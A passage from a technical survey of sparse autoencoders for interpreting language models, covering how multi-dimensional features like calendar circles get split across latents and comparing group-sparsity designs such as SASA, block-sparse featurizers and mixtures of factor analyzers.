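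Two rates determine the outcome. Suppose that feature frequencies fall with rank as i^−(1+α), and that the loss on each feature falls with additional latents as n^−β. If β is larger than α, tiling soon stops paying, and the number of features learned grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, the number of features grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents would yield only five times as many features. A single multi-dimensional feature can cause the problem. In a simulation where only the most common feature was multi-dimensional and β was far below α, an autoencoder with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features and used the other 97 million latents to tile that one feature.

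Michaud and colleagues do not settle whether real autoencoders are in this regime, since nobody knows α or β for a real network. For hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, they measured a β of about 0.05. For α, they suggest 0.5 to 0.7, based on how quickly firing rates fall across the latents in Gemma Scope. But their formula gives a slope of −(1 + α), so the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, would make α negative. Even a correct calculation would describe how often latents fire, which tiling and absorption can make different from how often features occur.

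Their strongest evidence against the harmful regime comes from features that vary in strength. When they replaced each hollow sphere with points between 0.5 and 2 from the origin, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. This is the four-latent solution for the months. Real features probably vary in strength, as the weekday circles in GPT-2 do.

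This result is hard to reconcile with the dilution in Llama. One possible reason is that Michaud and colleagues trained each autoencoder on a single feature, whereas an autoencoder for a language model has to share its active latents among many features. The objective may also favour some splitting, since Dalili and Mahdavi prove that under an L1 penalty, extra directions can lower the loss even when a basis already reconstructs the feature exactly.

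Extreme tiling should produce closely packed decoder directions, but Michaud and colleagues found few in Gemma Scope. Some autoencoders had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one they examined, each of these neighbours was dead. Close neighbours were more common in an autoencoder for the image classifier InceptionV1, though these may be duplicates. So although there is good evidence that autoencoders split multi-dimensional features, there is little evidence that they use huge numbers of latents to do it.

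### What tiling costs the interpreter

Moderate splitting can still make an autoencoder harder to use. A circle has no natural place to start tiling, so two training runs may divide it differently and reconstruct it equally well. Bhalla and colleagues found that decoder directions matched poorly between autoencoders of different designs, but the latents' responses along one concept matched closely. A researcher who checks whether individual latents reappear in another autoencoder might therefore mistake a stable feature for an unreliable one. *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream*, an Alignment Forum post, describes how latents for weekdays, months and years also split differently in autoencoders of different widths.

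Steering through a single latent is also difficult. Suppose an activation represents March, at 60 degrees, and a researcher wants to change it to June, at 150 degrees. Adding one unit of the June latent's direction moves the activation to 105 degrees, halfway between April and May, and increases its magnitude by 41 per cent. Adding more brings the angle closer to June but moves the activation further from the circle. To reach June, the researcher must also remove March, which may involve several latents. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains some earlier reports of weak or brittle steering, but they do not test it against other explanations.

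A feature spread across several latents is hard to describe because a person or an automated judge usually examines one latent at a time. "Fires on dates in March" may describe a latent accurately, but it doesn't show that the network arranges the months in a circle. If the feature is diluted, even a partial description may be wrong, because a latent that responds to parts of March, April and an unrelated topic has no simple meaning.

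### Regrouping latents after training

One response is to keep the objective unchanged and look for groups in the trained dictionary. Engels and colleagues found the calendar circles this way, by clustering latents according to the similarity of their decoder directions. For GPT-2, they used spectral clustering to sort about 25,000 latents into 1,000 clusters. Mistral's 65,536 latents were too many for that method, so they connected each latent to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set as a cluster. In Mistral, the month cluster reconstructed a circle on which "winter" lay between December and January.

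This method works best on features that the autoencoder has split into many closely spaced latents. Twelve month latents form a chain around the circle because each has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with its neighbours, so January and July end up in the same cluster although they point in opposite directions. If only five latents covered the circle, neighbours would be 72 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.31, and every link would fall below the threshold. If two perpendicular latents captured the whole feature, their similarity would be zero, so the method would not link them either. Engels and colleagues expected the sparsity penalty to prevent that two-latent solution, so their method relies on the autoencoder splitting the feature among many latents, which the method then regroups.

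When Engels and colleagues set the threshold too low, nearly all latents merged into one cluster, and when they set it too high, the weekday cluster broke apart. A fairly broad range in between worked, but they could recognise it because they already knew what the weekday cluster should look like. They also inspected about 2,000 of the Mistral clusters by hand and found no other clear examples. They suggest improving the method by also counting how often two latents fire on the same inputs.

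Bhalla and colleagues group latents entirely by when they fire. They record each latent as on (sᵢ = 1) or off (sᵢ = −1) and fit an Ising model, which physicists first used to describe magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct relationship between latents i and j after controlling for all the others. It is positive if they tend to fire together, negative if one tends to exclude the other, and zero if they are independent given the rest. The coupling therefore separates a direct link from a correlation that arises only because both latents depend on a third.

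The signs of the couplings between latents depend on how the feature is represented. Latents that capture a feature together have positive couplings. The twelve latents of a shattered circle have negative couplings, because a date in March activates the March latent and none of the others. A diluted feature has both kinds. The algorithm that forms the groups uses only the size of each coupling, not its sign, so latents that never fire together can still end up in the same group. The final step is to check whether the group's activity is low-dimensional.

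Bhalla and colleagues took three latents each for colours, days and temperature and tested five measures of similarity between them. Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent fires given that the other does, separated the three concepts most clearly. Similarity of decoder directions did not separate them. This supports grouping latents by activity, but nine latents chosen with the help of labels are weak evidence for preferring the Ising model over the simpler measure.

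The full method, applied to a BatchTopK autoencoder for Llama, recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias without labels. It also found a group the researchers had not looked for, which represents the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

Regrouping works least well under dilution, which produces the least distinct groups. The mixed couplings partly cancel any consistent pattern, and latents that respond to several concepts link groups that should be separate. Bhalla and colleagues find dilution in the language model they tested, so regrouping has the most difficulty with the case that seems most common. They call it a workaround until autoencoders treat multi-dimensional features as units from the start. Regrouping also cannot recover a rare feature that the autoencoder never learned because it used its latents to tile a common one.

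## Group sparsity as a penalty on subspaces

A researcher can divide the latents into G groups of b latents each before training and apply the sparsity penalty to the groups, instead of searching for groups in a trained dictionary. Training then determines which feature, if any, each group represents.

Let z_g be the b values in group g, and let W_g be the matrix whose columns are the group's decoder directions. The reconstruction is

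$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{g=1}^{G} W_g z_g$$

This is the ordinary decoder with its terms collected by group. If latents can be negative, the group's contribution W_g z_g can be any point in the subspace its directions span. Two such latents cover the plane of months, which took four ReLU latents.

### Counting groups and adding their lengths

The length of a group is ‖z_g‖₂, the square root of the sum of its squared latents. There are two standard group penalties:

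$$\|z\|_{2,0} = \#\{g : \|z_g\|_2 > 0\}, \qquad \|z\|_{2,1} = \sum_{g=1}^{G} \|z_g\|_2$$

The 2,0 norm counts the active groups, and the 2,1 norm, also known as the group lasso penalty, adds up the lengths of their activation vectors. With one latent per group, they reduce to the number of active latents and the L1 norm.

Four latents can be split into two groups, as in the codes (3, 4 | 0, 0) and (3, 0 | 4, 0). Both codes have two active latents and an L1 norm of 7, so their L0 and L1 penalties are equal. The 2,1 norm is 5 for the first code, which has one active group, and 7 for the second, which has two.

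We want to limit the number of active groups, but this count provides no gradient, and finding the best set of groups for an input is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) approximates the limit either by keeping a fixed number of groups or by penalising the sum of the lengths of the groups' activation vectors. This sum is convex, so with a fixed dictionary, any local minimum an optimiser finds is also a best solution.

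### The block soft-threshold

Suppose a group's decoder directions are perpendicular and have unit length. Let u be the group's coordinates for the part of the activation that other groups leave unexplained. The best values for the group minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|u - z_g\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z_g\|_2$$

The factor of one half, which the earlier loss did not have, simplifies the result. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) solves the problem by reducing it to a choice of length. Among all vectors of length ℓ, the closest to u points in the same direction as u, so the loss becomes ½(‖u‖ − ℓ)² + λℓ. Its derivative is zero at ℓ = ‖u‖ − λ. If ‖u‖ is smaller than λ, the best length is zero. The solution is the block soft-threshold:

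$$z_g = \max\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\|u\|_2},\ 0\right) u$$

*Convex and Network Flow Optimization for Structured Sparsity* (2011) equivalently describes the operation as subtracting from u the nearest point in a ball of radius λ. If u is inside the ball, the nearest point is u itself, so the result is zero.

With λ = 1, the block soft-threshold and the ordinary one, which reduces each latent separately, give these results:

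| Group before | Length | Each latent separately | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5.00 | (2, 3) | (2.40, 3.20) |
| (4, 0.5) | 4.03 | (3, 0) | (3.01, 0.38) |
| (0.8, 0.9) | 1.20 | (0, 0) | (0.14, 0.15) |
| (0.6, 0.7) | 0.92 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The group version never changes the angle, so a date in March stays in March. The ordinary version turns (3, 4) by about three degrees and moves (4, 0.5) onto an axis. In the third row, neither latent is large enough to stay nonzero by itself, but together they keep the group active.

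The group penalty still shrinks the contributions it does not set to zero, as the L1 penalty does. In the first row, it reduces the length of a contribution from 5 to 4.

If groups differ in width, their thresholds should differ too. In a group of width b, noise of the same size in every coordinate produces a vector whose typical length grows with √b, so wide groups would activate too easily under a single threshold. *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables* (Yuan and Lin, 2006) multiplies λ by √b, which makes its results resemble those of standard statistical tests in balanced experiments.

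### Why the penalty should depend only on length

Any rotation of a group's basis gives another description of the same contribution. If Q is a b-by-b rotation matrix, then

$$W_g z_g = (W_g Q^\top)(Q z_g)$$

The two sides use different decoder directions and latent values, but they add the same vector to the reconstruction. Fel and colleagues argue that a penalty on the feature itself should therefore be the same for both. Rotation can turn a vector into any other vector of the same length, so a penalty that rotation doesn't change can depend only on the vector's length.

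The L1 norm depends on the choice of basis. A contribution with coordinates (1, 0) has an L1 norm of 1, but after a 45-degree rotation of the basis its coordinates are (0.71, 0.71) and its L1 norm is 1.41. A penalty on the largest coordinate of each group can switch off whole groups, but it also depends on the basis, and the same rotation lowers it from 1 to 0.71. So a penalty can switch a group's latents on and off together and still depend on the basis.

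Yuan and Lin had the same complaint about the lasso, the L1 method in regression. A categorical variable such as occupation enters a regression as several numerical columns, and there are many equivalent ways to construct them. The lasso can select different variables depending on which construction is used, a problem the group lasso avoids.

Single coordinates in an autoencoder's group therefore have no fixed meaning. Two training runs could learn the same plane with axes 30 degrees apart, and neither pair of axes would be more correct. A label such as "fires on dates in March" may describe a latent in one run and none in the other. Fel and colleagues instead use the group's length to tell whether the feature is present, and apply principal component analysis to the group's contributions to see how the feature varies. This gives reproducible axes when the feature varies more in some directions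 than in others. But if months are spread evenly around a circle, the variance is the same in every direction of the plane, so the principal components are arbitrary too. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that finding a subspace does not provide interpretable coordinates within it, and they often rely on manual inspection.

The argument assumes that the directions within a group are perpendicular. If two unit directions are instead 60 degrees apart, a contribution of length 1 halfway between them needs the code (0.58, 0.58), which has length 0.82. A contribution of the same length at right angles to that one needs the code (1, −1), which has length 1.41. The 2,1 norm therefore penalises some values of the feature more than others of the same length, although the 2,0 norm is unaffected. A design that uses the 2,1 norm should keep each group's directions perpendicular or penalise the length of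 the contribution instead of the length of the code.

### A point at 45 degrees

The group penalty removes one reason for splitting a feature. Suppose, for example, that a feature traces a circle of radius 1, the dictionary has directions at 0 and 90 degrees, and λ is 0.1.

At 0 degrees, the L1 penalty shrinks a single latent from 1 to 0.9. The penalty is 0.09 and half the squared error is 0.005, for a total of 0.095. At 45 degrees, exact reconstruction requires both latents at 0.707, and the penalty shrinks each to 0.607. The total rises to 0.131, although the point is just as far from the origin.

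A third direction at 45 degrees reduces the loss there to 0.095, even though the first two already span the plane. Between 0 and 90 degrees, the worst points are now at 22.5 and 67.5 degrees, where another direction would help in the same way. At 135 degrees the loss is still 0.131, because the third direction is perpendicular to that point and cannot help. This table gives the loss at three angles:

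| Penalty and dictionary | 0° | 22.5° | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, two directions | 0.095 | 0.121 | 0.131 |
| L1, three directions | 0.095 | 0.102 | 0.095 |
| Group penalty, two directions | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.095 |

Under the L1 penalty, the loss is 0.095 at every angle only if the dictionary has a direction for each angle. The group penalty gives the same loss with only two directions, because it shrinks the length from 1 to 0.9 at every angle. Adding more directions in the plane would not reduce the loss.

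Dalili and Mahdavi prove the general version for the L1 penalty. Shrinkage leaves an error in every active coordinate, and a new direction that combines those coordinates can remove some of that error with a smaller penalty. Their proof applies when λ is small compared with the feature's size and the encoder finds the best code for each input.

Fel and colleagues make a similar argument for limits on the number of active latents. It generally takes b latents to represent a point in a b-dimensional subspace exactly, but one latent can approximate a small region. If the limit is tight, it can be better to tile the feature with many such latents, and Fel and colleagues regard this as the predictable result. They do not prove that training leads to tiling, and Dalili and Mahdavi caution that their L1 result does not establish this for TopK either. If the limit is on active groups instead, the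 whole subspace counts as only one group, so this reason for tiling no longer applies.

### Two groups that share a plane

The group penalty does not favour a single group over several that divide the same inputs between them. Suppose two groups span the same plane, one active for January to June and the other for July to December. Each input still activates one group, whose length shrinks from 1 to 0.9, so the loss is 0.095 at every angle. A single group for all twelve months would have the same loss and the same number of active groups per input, and so would twelve groups with one month each.

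The 2,1 norm even allows two groups to be active on the same input without increasing the penalty. If each supplies half of the contribution, their lengths are 0.45 and 0.45, which add up to the same 0.9. The sum of their lengths is never less than the length of the total contribution, and the two are equal when both groups point the same way. The 2,0 norm rules out this arrangement because it counts two groups instead of one, but it does not prevent the groups from being active on different inputs.

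Group sparsity removes the incentive to split a feature but doesn't create an incentive to merge its parts. Dalili and Mahdavi add a nuclear-norm penalty on each group's weights so that the split and merged versions are no longer penalized equally.

A limited dictionary could indirectly encourage keeping each feature in one group. In the allocation model of Michaud and colleagues, each extra latent on a circle reduced the loss slightly, which could make it more valuable than learning a rare feature. If groups are wide enough, a second group on the same plane doesn't reduce the loss, so the best dictionary would use that group for another feature. But training may not reach that dictionary, because if two groups already cover half a feature each, there may be no gradual way to move the whole feature into one of them.

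### The Bayesian argument for counting groups

Fel and colleagues also derive the 2,0 norm from a statistical model of activations. Each group is active with probability p, independently of the others. An inactive group is exactly zero, and an active group is drawn uniformly from a b-dimensional ball of radius R. This is a spike-and-slab prior, with the spike being the probability at zero and the slab being the uniform distribution over the ball. The activation is the sum of the groups' contributions plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every direction.

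The most probable code for an activation maximises the likelihood times the prior, which is the same as minimising the sum of their negative logarithms. The likelihood contributes the squared error divided by 2σ². An inactive group contributes −log(1 − p), and an active one contributes −log(p/V), where V is the volume of the ball. Activating a group therefore adds the same amount wherever the group's point lies in the ball. After multiplying by σ² and dropping constants, we get

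$$\min_z\ \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\|x - \sum_g W_g z_g\Big\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_{2,0}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \log\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\,V\right)$$

where no group may be longer than R. Rarer features and noisier activations both raise the cost of a group.

The slab need not be flat. According to Fel and colleagues, a Gaussian slab adds a penalty on the squared length of each active group. A density that falls exponentially with a group's length gives the 2,1 norm as the penalty if the prior has no spike at zero.

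The derivation makes several strong assumptions:

- The dictionary is fixed and already contains the right groups.
- Each feature lies in a linear subspace of dimension b. This is stricter than saying that the feature is a low-dimensional curve, because the count of characters in a line is a one-dimensional curve that needs about six dimensions.
- Every point in the ball is equally likely, whereas a circular feature leaves most of the ball empty.
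- Features occur independently of one another.
- The noise is Gaussian and equal in all directions.

Because of the first assumption, the model describes how to choose among the right groups but not how training would find them. If the dictionary contained two groups for the same plane, the most probable code could use either. The independence assumption excludes cases such as a "May" feature that occurs only with a general "month" feature. Chanin and colleagues found that this kind of dependence causes absorption, so the derivation gives no reason to expect group sparsity to prevent absorption.

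The penalty also depends on the units of measurement. Fel and colleagues conclude that wider groups incur a larger penalty because V scales as R^b, but V is a volume, so its value changes with the units. With p = 0.01, b = 2 and R = 1, λ is 5.7 times the noise variance. If we measure the same activations in units one tenth as large, R becomes 10 and λ becomes 10.3 times the noise variance. In practice, researchers choose λ or the number of active groups themselves.

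The penalty follows quite directly from the prior, which assumes that groups switch on independently and that each active group adds a fixed amount. The penalty therefore counts active groups, just as the same assumptions about single latents give a penalty that counts active latents. The derivation makes the assumptions behind group sparsity explicit, but whether networks satisfy them is an empirical question. Fel and colleagues present the model as a hypothesis about neural activations.

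### Earlier work on groups

Group sparsity is much older than sparse autoencoders for language models. In 2000, Hyvärinen and Hoyer used independent subspace analysis to learn groups of filters from natural images. Each group's response was the combined energy of its filters. Like the response of a complex cell in the visual cortex, it changed little when a pattern shifted slightly. Fel and colleagues point out that the earlier method discarded the position within the subspace to get this stability, whereas a grouped autoencoder keeps the position to describe the feature.

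Yuan and Lin popularised the group lasso in statistics, but they credit the penalty to a 1999 proposal by Bakin. They wanted to select whole variables in a regression. Their groups were known in advance from the meaning of the data, whereas an autoencoder has to learn what its groups represent.

Signal-processing researchers asked when an algorithm can identify the active groups from their sum. Eldar and Bölcskei (2008), in *Block-Sparsity*, assume a known dictionary and no noise. One of their algorithms, block orthogonal matching pursuit, works like ordinary orthogonal matching pursuit but selects a whole group at each step. The other finds the exact reconstruction with the smallest 2,1 norm. They prove that both recover any code with k active groups of width b if

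$$kb < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\mu_B} + b\right)$$

The block-coherence μ_B measures the overlap between groups. It equals c/b, where c is the largest cosine similarity between a vector in one group's subspace and a vector in another's. The condition then becomes k < ½(1 + 1/c), so with c = 0.1 the algorithms can recover up to five active groups, whatever their width.

Knowing the groups can considerably increase the number of active latents that are guaranteed to be recovered. Suppose b is 2, the largest similarity between two single directions is 0.1, and μ_B is 0.06. The condition for ordinary sparse codes guarantees recovery of at most five active latents, enough for two full groups, while the group condition guarantees recovery of up to four groups, or eight latents.

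But the guarantee's condition is too strict for the autoencoders that researchers train. Dalili and Mahdavi's main GPT-2 model has 4,096 groups of width 6 in a 768-dimensional space and activates 20 groups per token. That many subspaces cannot all be nearly perpendicular. Even in the best arrangement, some pair has a similarity of at least 0.087, so the condition covers at most six active groups. Recovery may still work for typical inputs, because the condition covers the worst case and is sufficient but not necessary. The amortization gap also applies, because a trained encoder selects all groups in one pass.

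### Other methods with the same name

Some papers use "group-sparse autoencoder" for methods that do not treat a group as a subspace feature. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, study models that represent images and text, or audio and text, in a shared space. Ordinary autoencoders for these models often learn latents that respond to only one kind of input. To counter this, Kaushik and colleagues apply the 2,1 norm to pairs of codes. If z is the code for an image and w is the code for its caption, the penalty is

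$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \sqrt{z_j^2 + w_j^2}$$

Here a group consists of one latent's values on an image and its caption. If the image activates one latent at strength 1 and the caption activates another at strength 1, the penalty is 2. If both activate the same latent at strength 1, the penalty is about 1.41. The lower penalty encourages the image and the caption to use the same latents, but each latent still has only one decoder direction.

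Li and Ren's *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization* uses groups to separate general concepts from specific ones, with the aim of preventing absorption. Its exponentially weighted group sparse autoencoder (EWG-SAE) divides the code into five groups, each a level in a hierarchy of concepts. To keep the levels apart, it halves the strength of the sparsity penalty from one group to the next.

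## Architectures that select groups instead of latents

The Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA) of Dalili and Mahdavi modifies a TopK autoencoder to select whole groups by their length, and adds a penalty when two groups cover the same subspace.

### A forward pass and a training step

Each group g has an encoder matrix E_g and a decoder matrix W_g. The encoder is linear, with no ReLU, so the latents can be negative:

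$$p_g = E_g x, \qquad z_g = \begin{cases} p_g & \text{if } \|p_g\|_2 \text{ is among the } s \text{ largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}, \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_g W_g z_g$$

In the main GPT-2 model, the encoder produces 24,576 numbers, six for each group. SASA computes the length of each group, keeps the 20 longest and sets the others to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the remaining 120 numbers.

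Suppose three groups have the values (3, 4), (4.5, 0) and (1, 1), and SASA keeps one group. Their lengths are 5, 4.5 and 1.41, so it keeps (3, 4) with both values unchanged. An ordinary TopK autoencoder limited to two latents would keep the 4.5 and the 4, and set the 3 to zero.

Each training step starts by rescaling every decoder direction to unit length. Otherwise, doubling a group's latent values and halving the lengths of its decoder directions would leave its contribution unchanged but make it more likely to be selected as one of the longest groups. SASA then reconstructs a batch of 4,096 tokens, computes the loss and updates the weights. For Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi select the longest groups across the whole batch, as BatchTopK does with latents, and switch to a fixed threshold on group length after training.

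The loss has three terms, averaged over the batch where they depend on the input:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} + \lambda \sum_{g} \|W_g E_g\|_*$$

The last term is the nuclear-norm penalty. The auxiliary loss trains dead groups, which are never selected. They get no training signal from the reconstruction error, while the nuclear-norm penalty keeps shrinking their weights. In the GPT-2 runs, SASA therefore takes, from the latents that have been zero for 100 training steps, the 384 with the largest values on the current input and trains them to fit the error that the selected groups left.

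A latent in a selected group is almost never exactly zero, so the dead latents are in effect the members of dead groups. But the auxiliary loss selects dead latents individually by their values, not by the norm of their group, so in this step SASA trains dead groups much as an ordinary TopK autoencoder trains dead latents.

### What the nuclear norm penalises

The product W_g E_g is the group's reconstruction map, which takes an activation and returns the group's contribution to the reconstruction. Its singular values measure how much it scales each of a set of perpendicular directions, and its nuclear norm is their sum. For example, a map that keeps a plane unchanged and removes everything perpendicular to it has two singular values of 1 and a nuclear norm of 2.

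A map's rank is the number of its nonzero singular values, and its nuclear norm is their sum. The nuclear norm therefore relates to rank as the L1 norm relates to the number of active latents, and penalizing it gives training a gradient towards fewer dimensions. This penalty also resembles weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, because a map's nuclear norm equals the smallest possible value of half the sum of squared weights across all encoder and decoder matrices whose product is that map.

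The penalty applies once to each group, no matter how many inputs use the group. If two groups each reconstruct half the months, both need a map that covers the plane, so the total nuclear norm is about 4 rather than 2 with a single group.

Suppose the circle of months has radius 1, one group is active per input and λ = 0.1. With a single group, the best map returns every point at 90 per cent of its radius. The squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.1 · (0.9 + 0.9) = 0.18, so the total is 0.19.

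Two groups could instead divide the circle. A vector and its negative have the same length, and SASA's encoder has no bias, so a group selected for March is also selected for September, the opposite point on the circle. One group can take the months nearest the January–July axis, and the other the months nearest the April–October axis. Even with the best maps for this division, the total is 0.33. Without the penalty, the two arrangements would have the same loss.

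The nuclear norm discourages splitting a feature's regions across groups, but not splitting its axes. If one group held only the January–July axis and another only the April–October axis, their maps would each have a nuclear norm of 1, and the total would be the same as for a single group. But reconstructing most dates would then require both groups, so SASA's limit on active groups discourages this arrangement.

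### The recovery theorem

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that SASA's objective favours one group per feature under four conditions:

- The inputs contain a single feature, spread evenly over a sphere of radius t in a subspace of dimension d, where d is at least 2.
- SASA activates one group per input.
- The group width is at least d.
- The penalty weight satisfies 0 < λ < t²/d.

At every global minimum of the objective, one group then handles almost every input, and its contributions span exactly the feature subspace. The group's map projects onto that subspace and multiplies the result by 1 − λd/(2t²), which is 0.9 in the example. The map is unique, but any group can implement it.

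The proof compares the penalty a group incurs with the error it removes. If two groups split the inputs, neither receives as much variation along any direction as a single group would. Each therefore removes less error for the same penalty, so the total of error and penalty is higher than with one group.

The first condition excludes most activations in practice, because a language model's activation contains many features at once and SASA must choose several groups from their sum. The length of p_g then includes interference from features in other groups, and the theorem does not show that the encoder still selects the right groups. Dalili and Mahdavi leave this to later work. The theorem also describes the best possible solution, which training may not reach. It assumes an even distribution over the whole sphere, but the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, follows a thin curve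 through six dimensions.

The penalty can also erase rare features. Suppose the months occur on only a share p of the inputs and the other inputs are zero. The possible reduction in error falls as p falls, but the penalty stays the same, so the shrinkage factor becomes 1 − λd/(2pt²). With λ = 0.1, a circle of radius 1 that is present on a tenth of the inputs shrinks to zero. Preserving features that occur once in thousands of tokens requires a very small penalty, which discourages splitting only weakly.

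Dalili and Mahdavi tested superposed features on synthetic data in which each input was the sum of four of 256 features, each with 1 to 16 dimensions. They set the nuclear-norm penalty to zero. With groups of width 16, one group was enough to span 90 per cent of a feature's subspace for features of up to 12 dimensions, while 16-dimensional features needed 1.2 groups on average. The encoder evidently learned the right subspaces from summed inputs. But the count would also be one if several groups each spanned the same subspace and divided its inputs among them, so it cannot rule out splitting by region.

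Another synthetic experiment measured how the penalty affects the effective rank of groups of width 10, defined as the number of singular values needed to reach 90 per cent of their summed squares. The penalty lowered the effective rank more in groups that matched one-dimensional features (from 7.1 to 4.2) than in groups that matched eight-dimensional ones (from 8.1 to 7.9). However, the groups that needed only one dimension still used about four. Explained variance fell from 98.3 to 97.2 per cent.

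### Three block-sparse featurizers

Fel and colleagues built three grouped autoencoders, which they call block-sparse featurizers, for vision models. All three have a linear decoder and latents that can be negative, but they differ in how they select the active groups.

The vanilla featurizer is close to SASA without the nuclear norm. It has separate encoder and decoder weights and keeps the k longest groups. Fel and colleagues limit the total size of each group's decoder matrix to prevent groups from being selected through scale alone. They initialize the encoder as a scaled copy of the decoder, which prevents most dead groups.

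The Grassmannian featurizer takes its name from the Grassmannian, the mathematical space whose points are subspaces of a given dimension. Each group's decoder directions are perpendicular and have unit length, and the encoder reuses them:

$$p_g = \gamma\, W_g^\top x$$

All groups share one learned scale, γ. The directions gradually drift from perpendicular during training, so Fel and colleagues make them perpendicular again every 20 steps.

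SASA and the vanilla featurizer rank groups by code length, which can differ from the length of a group's contribution when its directions are not perpendicular. The gate may then select the group for some values of a feature but not others. The Grassmannian featurizer keeps the directions in each group perpendicular, so code length is proportional to contribution length.

The shared weights are a drawback when groups overlap, because the Grassmannian encoder must read a group along the same directions that it writes. It therefore picks up part of any other active group that is not perpendicular to the one it is reading. A separate encoder can learn to read along directions that avoid the other groups.

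The group lasso featurizer selects groups with the block soft-threshold instead of keeping a fixed number of them, and it learns a separate threshold for each group. Its loss includes the 2,1 norm as a penalty. Fel and colleagues apply this penalty only while the number of active groups is above a target, because adjusting its weight λ alone gave them less control over sparsity.

| Design | Encoder | Directions in a group | Selection | Control of rank |
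|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASA | Free | Unit length, any angles | The s longest groups | Nuclear-norm penalty |
| Vanilla | Free | Limited total size, any angles | The k longest groups | None below the group width |
| Grassmannian | Tied to the decoder | Perpendicular, unit length | The k longest groups | Decoder rank fixed at the group width |
| Group lasso | Free | Any angles | Shrinkage with a learned threshold | No direct control |

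All three featurizers can also use an auxiliary loss that works on whole groups, training the k longest unselected groups to fit the remaining error. None of the three has a term like SASA's nuclear norm, which would make the loss lower when one group represents a subspace than when two do.

### Why the latents can be negative

With ReLU, a group could only add its directions in positive amounts, so its contributions would fill a cone instead of the whole subspace. If a group's two directions point to January and April, for example, the cone covers only the quarter of the circle between them. With six perpendicular directions, the cone covers one sixty-fourth of the space they span.

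Extra latents can remove this restriction. Positive combinations of three directions 120 degrees apart cover the whole plane, and d + 1 directions are enough for a subspace of dimension d. Some features may already fit inside a cone, as GPT-2's weekday circle does because it is offset from the origin. Fel and colleagues mainly object that the sum-of-subspaces model gives no reason to exclude the rest of the subspace.

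Negative latents can also merge features that should be separate. Elhage and colleagues found that a toy network sometimes stored two unrelated features as opposite directions on one line. Two ReLU latents can represent these features separately, but a single group that allows negative latents covers both directions.

Francel (2026) introduced a related design in *SMixAE: Towards unsupervised manifold discovery in language models*. According to Fel and colleagues, its encoder projects the activation into a larger space, shrinks the negative values with LeakyReLU, and divides the result among units called experts. Each expert compresses its share to a few coordinates. SMixAE keeps the experts with the longest codes across the batch and adds their decoded contributions. An expert resembles a group, but its encoder is nonlinear. Since LeakyReLU shrinks negative values without removing them,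 the argument about cones applies only loosely to SMixAE.

### Mixtures of factor analyzers

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, start from a different picture of activation space. They divide it into regions and give each region a centre and a small subspace that describes how activations vary around the centre. The statistical model behind this, the mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), dates from the 1990s. It generates an activation by choosing one component c and then a point near that component's centre:

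$$x = \mu_c + A_c u + \varepsilon$$

The vector μ_c is the centre, the columns of A_c span the local subspace, u holds the coordinates within it and ε is noise. Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 components on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with ten local dimensions per component. They initialised the centres by clustering activations, then fitted all the parameters to maximise the likelihood of the activations.

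To decompose an activation, the model computes how likely each component is to have produced it. These probabilities, called responsibilities, add up to one. The reconstruction is the average of the components' reconstructions, weighted by responsibility.

A weighted average of reconstructions cannot replace their sum. Suppose one feature contributes (1, 0) and another contributes (0, 1), so the activation is (1, 1) when both are present. For simplicity, suppose also that two components are centred at the origin and each covers one axis. They reconstruct the activation as (1, 0) and (0, 1). Every weighted average of these lies on the line between them, where the closest point to (1, 1) is (0.5, 0.5). A grouped autoencoder adds the two contributions, which gives (1, 1).

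The responsibilities express uncertainty about which single component is right, not the presence of several features. Giving every combination of features its own component would require a mixture with more than 10 million components for 128 features that occur four at a time.

### A comparison on synthetic sums

Fel and colleagues compared these designs on data built from 128 known features in a 128-dimensional space. Half the features were line segments, and the rest were circles, discs, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls and helices. Each input was the sum of points from four randomly chosen features, without noise. The feature subspaces have nearly 240 dimensions in total, so they must overlap. This makes the test harder in one respect than the synthetic benchmark of Bhalla and colleagues, where all the subspaces could fit without overlapping.

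For each feature, Fel and colleagues found the group whose activity best predicted when the feature was present. They then measured how much of the variance in the feature's true contribution this group alone reconstructed. For the TopK autoencoder, they allowed as many latents as the feature's subspace has dimensions.

| Design | R² as designed | R² after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares with the true subspaces | 0.99 | |
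| Three block-sparse featurizers | 0.93–0.97 | |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK | 0.53 | |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |

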